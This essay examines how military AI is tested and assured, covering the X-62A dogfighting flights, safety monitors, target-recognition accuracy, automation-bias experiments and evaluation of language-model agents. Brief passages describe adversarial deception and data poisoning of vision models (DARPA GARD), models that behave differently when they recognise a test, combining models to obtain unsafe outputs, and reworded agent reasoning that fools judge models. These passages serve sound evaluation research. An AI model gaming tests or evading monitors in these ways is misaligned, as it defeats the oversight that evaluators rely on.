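AI had flown the real X-62A before the Guardrails tests, in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE). The programme's aim, quoted in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), was to increase trust in combat autonomy, with dogfighting (close-range air combat) as the test problem. In an early stage, eight companies entered AI agents in a simulated dogfighting tournament. One agent beat a human pilot 5–0, also in simulation. But according to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet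 trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

The move to a real aircraft took less than three years. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software into the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California in early December 2022 and made several flights over several days. At first the AI fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a real opponent, an F-16 with a human pilot.

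The team began the live encounters with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a safety pilot who saw the AI turn the wrong way would have had little more than a second to react. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

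Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Recertifying the whole aircraft after every change would have made this pace very difficult. The team could work so fast because the safety pilots could take control by a means that did not depend on the AI.

The changes also mean that no single version of the software flew all 21 flights. Even if one version had, without anyone needing to intervene, the formula for clean trials would show only that the intervention rate was below about 13 per cent per flight. The flights support the claim that a skilled team with safety pilots aboard can test AI in a fighter, even in close combat manoeuvres, without an accident. That is narrower than the official claim that the X-62A proved non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace.

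The flight trials provide even less evidence about how well the AI fights. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory did not say whether the AI or the human pilot won. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. An enemy pilot would not follow a test plan and would try to hide from the sensors or confuse them.

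Such limits are normal in early flight tests. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation behind another, with run-time assurance to prevent a collision. The plan allowed only two aircraft, in daylight, with no opponent. Engineers would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. These restrictions make the flights safer but narrow the operating conditions that the results cover.

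Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was never the real goal and that the lessons applied to any task for an autonomous system. Such wide applicability is plausible for lessons about testing, such as how to update software quickly and build up to dangerous manoeuvres, but less plausible for the flying results. Steering behind an opponent is largely a geometry problem, and success at it provides little evidence that an AI can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

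According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme's combat manoeuvre demonstrations continued in 2024. By June 2026 the flights had moved to standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling one in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had added a kit that connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI and can take over with a switch.

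The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so a group of modified F-16s should allow far more testing. DARPA plans to use them in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which will involve several AI agents flying at once and combat beyond visual range. DARPA's announcement did not give a number of flights or any results against opponents. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who led the test pilot school during the X-62A dogfights and later managed the new programme, said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

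DARPA also expects the work to contribute to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters. A remote operator might be able to intervene, but not if an enemy jammed the link, so automatic safeguards would have to do much of what the safety pilots did at Edwards and Eglin.

### What a monitor cannot protect

For the armed drone, run-time assurance would make monthly retraining much easier. The army could install a new network without verifying the boundary monitor again, as long as the drone still flew and braked in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues call run-time assurance a near-term route to certification, and ASTM has published a standard for its use in uncrewed aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority likewise suggests "safety net" designs for uncrewed aircraft whose software adapts in flight. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor does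 not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. The army would still need new evidence about how often the retrained network attacks the wrong object.

Like a proof, a monitor covers only limits that engineers can write down. It can block an attack outside the permitted area, after the permitted time or within 500 metres of a hospital marked on a map, but it can't tell an armoured carrier from a school bus. The army could add a second neural network to check the first one's choice of target, which might catch some mistakes. But the second network would also be a learned component and need its own evidence, and the same decoy might fool both.

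Even a verified monitor makes bad decisions if its sensors are wrong. Auto GCAS does not act when a system it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible when a pilot is aboard to fly the aircraft. The drone has nobody aboard, and an enemy may be sending it false satellite signals. If these put its calculated position a kilometre from its true one, the monitor can calculate everything correctly and still let the drone leave the permitted area. Checks for implausible readings may catch a sudden jump in position but miss a slow drift.

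Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. A safeguard that deals with the most urgent danger first may pull up and cross into the forbidden airspace. Engineers can design one monitor that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but this costs more and takes longer, and sometimes no such manoeuvre exists.

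The method also needs a safe backup. A ground robot can stop and a small drone can hover, while an aeroplane can at least fly in circles, although this may make it an easy target in combat. For the armed drone, holding fire is usually safe before an attack, but once it has fired, the monitor may have no way to recall the weapon. When an unidentified aircraft approaches a ship, a monitor on the ship's air-defence system has no safe backup to switch to, because firing may kill airline passengers and holding fire may lead to the loss of the ship.

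## Trials of target recognition and human supervision

A monitor cannot distinguish an armoured carrier from a school bus, so the armed drone depends on its network to do so. People often describe such a network with a single accuracy figure, which can mislead even when correct.

Suppose the network correctly classifies 95 per cent of military targets and 95 per cent of everything else, and that 1 in 100 objects in the valley is a target. Of 10,000 objects, 100 are targets and 9,900 are not. The network raises an alarm at 95 of the targets and at 495 tractors, lorries and sheds, which are 5 per cent of the other objects. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are real.

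Let π be the share of objects that are targets, r the recall (the share of targets that the network finds) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of other objects that it mistakes for targets). Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When targets are rare, the false-alarm rate applies to far more objects than recall does. For nine in ten alarms to be real targets, with no loss of recall, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 940.

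The same network looks much better if half the vehicles in view are targets, because 95 per cent of its alarms are then real. Testers who build a collection of half carriers and half other vehicles will measure that figure, but it will not apply to the valley. The network is still useful there as a filter. Only five of the 9,410 objects it passes over are targets, so an analyst could use it to discard empty scenery and lose few targets. But its accuracy is far too low for a weapon that attacks whatever sets off an alarm.

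### A missile detector with a new view

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile that a sensor viewed at a slant. When it had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down, it was correct about 25 per cent of the time.

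Simpson worried more about the program's confidence. Recognition programs usually attach a score to each answer, and if the scores are well calibrated, answers scored at 90 per cent are right nine times in ten. Simpson said this program was confident of being right 90 per cent of the time. The common safeguard of sending low-scoring answers to a person would probably have caught few of these mistakes, because the wrong answers apparently came with high scores.

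The test shows that a change of view can ruin a program's performance without any sign of this in its scores. It does not show how much the angle mattered, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Defense One's report gives neither the number of images nor the program's accuracy in the original conditions, so the size of the fall in accuracy is unknown. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which suggests that it was used in combat, but Simpson had described only data from a second sensor.

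He blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should continue such programs. Armed forces often have plenty of imagery from overhead but very little from other angles. The obvious remedy is to collect more data, but it is much harder to film Russian missile launchers from every side than to send out a car to film more pedestrians, as a driverless car company can.

### Project Maven on unfamiliar ground

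The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite pictures and other data. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

The journalist Katrina Manson gives a less flattering account in her book on the project, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

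Both accounts could be true. Suppose a program correctly classifies 80 per cent of targets and 80 per cent of other objects. If fewer than one object in five is a target, more than half of the program's alarms will be false. The two figures may also come from different versions of the software or different ways of counting.

The best-known comparison with people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times's summary, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The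 algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

Bad weather hides objects from people too, and Air Force Times gives no figure for human performance in those conditions. Some of the fall below 30 per cent may therefore be due to the weather rather than a weakness in the system, and only a trial that gave people and the system the same pictures could separate the two causes. The Philippine result is harder to attribute to difficult pictures, since a green background should hardly trouble a human analyst.

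The earlier example of the drone in novel conditions used an invented failure rate of 20 per cent. In these trials, the software was wrong at least 70 per cent of the time under the worst conditions. The two figures measure different things, because a recognition mistake can be a missed vehicle or a wrong label, whereas the example counted only attacks on wrong objects. Still, the trials suggest the example did not exaggerate how sharply performance can fall.

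These results show that particular programs failed under particular conditions, and one such failure refutes a claim that the program works everywhere. They do not give a failure rate for combat. To calculate one, the Pentagon would need to know how often its forces meet jungle, snow and wrecked tanks, and how well the software performs with each. The published cases are also unrepresentative, because officials and journalists had reasons to pick striking ones and most ordinary results stay secret.

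The figures are also old. Air Force Times relied on the numbers from 2021 and 2024 when it examined Maven in 2026, and no comparable measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Maven has changed a great deal since then, so the 60 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to its present accuracy. Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, still maintains that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in conditions consistent with their training, but this is an expert judgement without new trial data.

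Developers can repair a known weakness, such as poor performance in snow, by collecting and labelling pictures of those conditions and retraining the network. But *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. An army that enters a new country may have to fight there for some time before it has that many.

### Camouflage, decoys and DARPA's testbed

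Enemies deliberately make targets harder to recognize. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it better suited to large offensives, in which vehicles move in the open. His figure is an estimate, not a trial result, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and so has little reason to understate what they can do.

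Camouflage lowers recall, while decoys lower precision. Suppose the developers improve the drone's network so that it mistakes only 1 in 1,000 ordinary objects for a target. It now raises 95 real alarms and about 10 false ones in the valley, so 90 per cent are real. If the enemy then sets up 300 decoys and the network mistakes half of them for targets, that adds 150 false alarms, and the share of real ones drops to 37 per cent.

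DARPA has studied deception of this general kind since 2019, when it announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In DARPA's example, small visual changes to a stop sign caused a self-driving car's software to mistake it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign, though a person would still read it correctly. Most defences at the time protected against specific attacks defined in advance, and DARPA wanted defences that would work more broadly. This was hard, according to the summary in DARPA's *GARD*, because attackers needed less and less knowledge of the system they were attacking and their methods held up well against countermeasures.

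GARD gave researchers a testbed called Armory. They can run a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario, then alter the scenario and see whether the result repeats. According to DARPA, Armory draws on a software library that covers four kinds of threat:

- evasion, in which an attacker changes what the system sees;
- poisoning, in which he corrupts the training data;
- extraction, in which he copies the model by studying its answers;
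- inference, in which he works out what the training data contained.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed tools from its GARD programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. At the time, officials still accepted that the US military's computer vision could be tricked, so GARD had evidently not removed the danger.

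A shared testbed lets testers compare two defences under the same attacks and repeat the comparison each time the army retrains a network. But GARD originally aimed to protect against attacks that nobody had defined in advance, and testers cannot demonstrate such protection with a collection of known attacks. In the drone's assurance case, results from such a testbed could replace the word "None" beside the sub-claim about deception, but the gap about the opponent's own decoys would remain.

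### What a human reviewer can add

The usual remedy for an unreliable network is to have a person approve each attack. American rules encourage this by exempting the armed drone from both senior reviews if an operator selects every target. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Air Force Times all leave the final decision to an operator.

Supporters of this remedy expect the reviewer to notice when something is wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that operators can second-guess AI when its use is restricted, because they have a fairly good idea of what the results of a narrow task should look like. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar case for Maven's main software platform, on which users can validate the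 labels that AI has attached to objects. It concludes that the platform can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour. Its description of the platform draws on unpublished documents from Palantir, which built it. The fact that users can validate labels does not show how often they catch a wrong one.

How much a reviewer adds depends on what he knows that the network does not. Suppose he examines the 590 alarms from the valley, of which 95 are real and 495 false:

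| The reviewer | Real targets approved | Wrong objects approved | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves everything | 95 | 495 | 16 per cent |
| approves half at random | about 48 | about 248 | 16 per cent |
| is fooled by half of the false alarms and otherwise right 95 per cent of the time | about 90 | about 260 | 26 per cent |
| judges independently and is right 95 per cent of the time | about 90 | about 25 | 78 per cent |

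An independent reviewer rejects about four in five wrong attacks. A reviewer who rejects at random halves the number of wrong attacks but also halves the number of right ones, and the army could get the same result by flying half as many drones. The third row is the most realistic for a reviewer who looks at the same picture as the network, because a decoy or blurred image that misled the network may well mislead the reviewer too.

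To judge independently, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a second sensor, a view from another side, or a report that the farmer keeps his tractors behind that wall. A cropped image with a box around it and the words "armoured carrier, 90 per cent" gives him mostly the network's own classification, and Simpson's test showed how unreliable such a percentage can be. Checking a location against the same outdated records that the system used is no better. Former military officials have blamed such outdated data for the American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026.

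The supervisor also sees only what the network shows him, so he is not asked about the five carriers it missed. If it missed a bus parked beside a real target, he may not know the bus is there.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with good information may not use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The opposite mistake, rejecting sound advice from a machine, is called *algorithm aversion*.

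Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants used a short guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, in which they had ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

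Participants' tendency to change their answers after AI advice first rose with experience of AI, then fell. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than those who know nothing or a lot. However, few people were at the top of the index, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

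These percentages count changes to right answers as well as to wrong ones, so they are not error rates. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser they believe to be well tested. The participants who did best in practice followed advice less. Those with five correct answers changed their minds after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those with none.

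Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes using the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Those figures understate the problem because they include the trials, roughly half, in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues also counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and AI background, which gave rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

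Military training is one possible explanation for the gap, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish it. The cadets were much better at the task before they received any advice, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the comparison group. The statistical adjustment accounts for that difference but not for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part.

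Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people undervalue good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. In the comparison group, they count 718 rejections in 1,592 trials. If the advice was correct in half of those trials, people rejected correct advice nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues say that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind that the design would produce, about 1,560 (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9). If the count does include people who already agreed with the AI, the rates for accepting wrong advice are too low, because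 they include people who were already wrong before the AI could mislead them.

The cadets' response to the labels is the result most relevant to assurance. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled "extensively tested" (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent), while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in real life if the label were true. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets who relied on the label gained nothing by it. An army should want reviewers to adjust their trust to the test evidence, but those reviewers cannot make up for evidence that is missing or wrong.

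Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their subjects were cadets, and no comparable trial with serving officers appears to be public. Earlier work on attitudes by Lushenko and Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that American military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about its proper use. Those attitudes don't show how the respondents would act when the screen gave a wrong answer.

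These experiments show that some people, including future officers, will abandon a correct identification because a machine contradicts it. They don't measure how often a trained analyst would do so after months of using the same system, knowing that a mistake may kill someone. Such an analyst might do so less often because he knows the task and the stakes, or more often because the system has usually been right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If an army improves its network, its reviewers may therefore become worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

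### Seconds for each target

Speed is one of the main reasons for adopting these systems. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has tested Maven in a series of exercises since 2020. The aim is for small teams to examine 1,000 possible targets an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Kahn and colleagues mention a team of about twenty people doing work that once needed more than two thousand. If twenty people examined 1,000 possible targets an hour, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, assuming nobody took breaks or checked anyone else's work.

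That could be enough to reject a shed but hardly enough to find out who is inside a lorry. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that adding language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. One officer Manson interviewed described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may have been a sensible response to a run of obvious targets, but an observer could not tell from the approvals alone, because careful and careless reviewers leave the same record when the machine is right.

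Some mistakes also take expertise to spot. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that AI drafting battle plans in a 2025 US Air Force experiment made subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The official who described the errors wanted a person to check every plan for the foreseeable future. There may be time for that when a plan takes hours to carry out, but an operator whose drone is closing on a vehicle at 30 metres per second has very little time to check for mistakes.

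Some of Maven's developers think that the human is the weaker part of the pair. Kraus quotes one who had witnessed an American attack on friendly forces in 2011 and believed that an algorithm would never have taken the shot. In the Pentagon's own comparison, analysts were wrong about one time in six. If a reviewer is right 84 per cent of the time and always follows his own view, the pair will also be right 84 per cent of the time, however good the network becomes. Kahn and colleagues cite a case from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. But in the public figures for object recognition, analysts still do better than the machine, and nobody has published newer figures that show the reverse.

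Human approval also serves to establish who is responsible for an attack. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at US Central Command, told a panel in 2026 that responsibility would ultimately fall on a commander and never on a machine or a software engineer. An army may want to keep a person in charge for that reason alone, even though assigning responsibility does not make the approvals more accurate.

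If the army wants to count the reviewer as a safeguard in the drone's assurance case, it has to test him as well. Testers could mix known wrong suggestions with right ones, present them at the pace he would face in war and with the information he would have, and count how many wrong ones he approves. The formula for clean trials also applies to him. To be 95 per cent confident that he approves fewer than 1 in 100 wrong suggestions, the testers need to show him about 300 wrong suggestions, and he has to reject every one. They would also have to test enough other reviewers to learn how much people differ, and repeat the exercise late in a long shift.

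## Evaluating language models and agents for military use

The drone's network answers one question about each object, and the reviewer can approve or reject the answer. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, accepts any typed request. If the army also gave one to its brigade headquarters, officers might use it in a single morning to summarise patrol reports, translate an intercepted message, draft a supply plan and check the plan against the fuel in stock. Testers who had measured only how well it summarises would know little about its arithmetic.

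### Why a language model is harder to assure than a recogniser

The range of tasks is already enormous. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*, 1.7 million of the Department of Defense's 3 million staff actively use GenAI.mil, its platform for such models. The department expects them to use one of the new models for anything from market research to supply-chain management. Nobody could write a separate test for everything 1.7 million people might ask. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes the department as lacking standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method.)

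The army could at least describe the drone's operating conditions as daylight, open farmland and no snow. It is hard to define such conditions for a language model. Those to exclude might include a very long report, an unfamiliar abbreviation, two sources that contradict each other, or an instruction that an enemy has hidden in a captured document. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, a law firm's briefing, contrasts vehicles, which usually arrive with a clear function and obvious practical limits, with AI tools, which users can easily reconfigure, connect to other systems and use for new purposes.

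A language model can also give different answers to the same question. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found substantial variation between runs, even under settings that users expect to prevent it. A single score can hide this variation. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. It may always fail on the same ten, in which case testers can find out what those ten have in common and warn users. Or it may have a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, so that it could fail on any of them and would have a 59 per cent chance of answering the same question correctly five times in a row. Testers have to repeat each question to tell these cases apart.

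The army can freeze the drone's network, but companies replace their language models every few months, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule pushes its users to adopt the new ones. Sometimes the supplier changes too. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off that company's models by October. Test results for Anthropic's models provide little evidence about their replacements.

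A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, which weakens any inference from test to use.

### Published error rates

Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark that measures how often models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Frontier models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, the models invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time.

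These figures are a poor guide to how often the headquarters model would make mistakes. Suppliers have since replaced the models tested, in some cases several times. The questions also test general knowledge, whereas officers would often give the model their own reports to work from. It might make far fewer mistakes when summarising a report, or more if the report were full of unfamiliar military shorthand. The figures do show that the error rate depends heavily on the model and the kind of question, with a threefold difference on short factual questions alone. An army therefore can't apply the error rate from one task to another.

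Error rates for military tasks would be more useful, but no scores from a 2026 military or intelligence benchmark appear to be public. Several American agencies are still looking for ways to produce them. In February the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked companies what they could offer. DARPA wants a simulated market in which researchers can observe whether AI agents adapt, collaborate or deceive. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the civilian US standards institute, announced in July that it would grade models on data it keeps private. This resembles the Pentagon's rule about withholding test photographs from developers.

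### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by using software tools. If the headquarters turns its model into an agent, an officer can ask for a resupply plan, and the agent will look up stocks, query the units, calculate loads, compare routes and draft the orders. Suppose this takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 20 steps are right is

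0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The agent makes a mistake somewhere in almost one plan in five. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 36 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 82 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent |

To get 99 per cent of 20-step plans entirely right, the agent could make a mistake in only about one step in 2,000. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes before they affect anything, its success rate over 20 steps rises from 82 to 90 per cent.

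Errors are seldom independent, so a plan's actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose one request in 100 involves a corrupted map that ruins every step, and the agent otherwise never fails. Each step then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and so does the whole plan. But an agent that scores 99 per cent on short, separate exercises may do worse at step 15 of a long task, when it has to keep track of everything it has already done.

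Step scores can also hide serious failures. If the agent misreads the fuel stock at step 3 and does everything else correctly, it scores 19 out of 20 but produces a plan that leaves the vehicles stranded. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks. If the true failure rate is 18 per cent, ten runs have an 86 per cent chance of including a failure, so a small test will probably reveal a problem this common, provided that the testers can recognise a bad plan.

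### Testing agents for command and control

Command and control is the work of directing forces, from setting an operation's aim to adjusting the plan as events unfold. In June 2026 the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence in such agents existing test methods could justify.

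They did not test any agents. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. For each kind of practice, they worked out what testers have to assume about the system for the results to mean anything. They also interviewed about a dozen experts and used five hypothetical military scenarios to examine the consequences. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

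| What testers usually assume | Why it may not hold for an agent |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that they can sample | It composes new sequences of actions |
| They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It may gain tools and further agents after approval |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Small early differences grow from step to step |
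| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Its objective is fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tested parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
| An operator can supervise it | It may act faster than anyone can follow |

In one of the scenarios, an agent recommends how to allocate units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another and, an hour before the main attack begins, moving the unit that screens it. Testers commonly sort cases into classes and try one from each, which works well when all cases in a class behave alike. Here both proposals count as "reassign a unit", so testers might try only the harmless one and approve a system that leaves the main force exposed.

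In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. It decides which radars and other sensors to query, and it carries its conclusions over from one watch to the next. The officer taking over the watch receives these conclusions mixed with actual observations and cannot tell them apart. After a month, the agent's behaviour may depend on thousands of remembered items added since it was tested. Because nobody has changed the software, normal practice does not trigger a new test.

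In a third scenario, one agent splits a campaign plan among three others, which work separately on supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans are based on different positions and timings for the same forces. Testing the three agents one at a time would not reveal the inconsistency. Staff officers who used to coordinate such plans by talking to one another might have noticed it, but the first agent has taken over that job.

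Some experimental evidence supports the worry about combinations. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time using either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time using them together. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the result does not show how often cooperating agents would fail by accident.

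Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support broad claims such as "this agent plans reliably", but that testers could support narrower ones once the methods mature. They propose ten kinds of claim. For the resupply agent, the army might try to show that:

- it is suitable for drafting supply plans for one brigade, and for nothing else;
- testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final plan looks sensible;
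- separate software blocks any order to move ammunition unless an officer has approved it;
- when the agent plans the same delivery 50 times, its fuel estimates stay within a stated range.

The third of these applies run-time assurance to an agent. Engineers can specify a rule such as "no ammunition orders without approval", but they would struggle to specify a rule that prevents foolish orders in general.

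The second takes a lot of work because somebody has to read the steps. Developers often give the job to another language model, but Richard and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are unreliable. In the first benchmark to compare them with expert reviewers, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can change when someone rewords the scoring instructions without changing the meaning. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judges' rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to explore results and decide what people should review first, but would not rely on them for certification.

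Some evidence can only be gathered once the agent is in service. The army could keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved, give it a sample of the requests that the working agent receives, and compare their responses. A growing difference would show that memory had changed the agent's behaviour, but not whether the change was for the worse, since the working agent may have learnt that a bridge is down. Richard and colleagues therefore want approvals to expire and named people to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty.

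Their study's main weakness is that they inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods. Most of the literature they used was written before agents entered service, and classified programmes may already have better methods. They did not examine whether an operator can supervise an agent in practice, which they consider the largest gap.

Several of the eight problems also depend on how the army builds its agent. If the army erases the agent's memory after each task, fixes its list of tools and limits it to three named databases, testers can rely on more of their usual assumptions. But the warship agent is useful partly because it remembers the previous watch. Much as with the drone's operating conditions, the army can get better evidence by accepting a less capable agent.

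### The Pentagon's search for a test system

On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a way to test any supplier's AI on government tasks. The unit runs the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, 2026). The project consists of a set of benchmarks based on actual government work and an evaluation harness, which is software that gives the tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the results. The harness has to work on secret networks and on computers with no outside connection.

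For the benchmarks, companies must identify which abilities matter for a mission, break them into measurable tasks and define what counts as a good answer. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that they must also set baselines using open models and make it hard to game the benchmarks by, for example, training a model on the questions.

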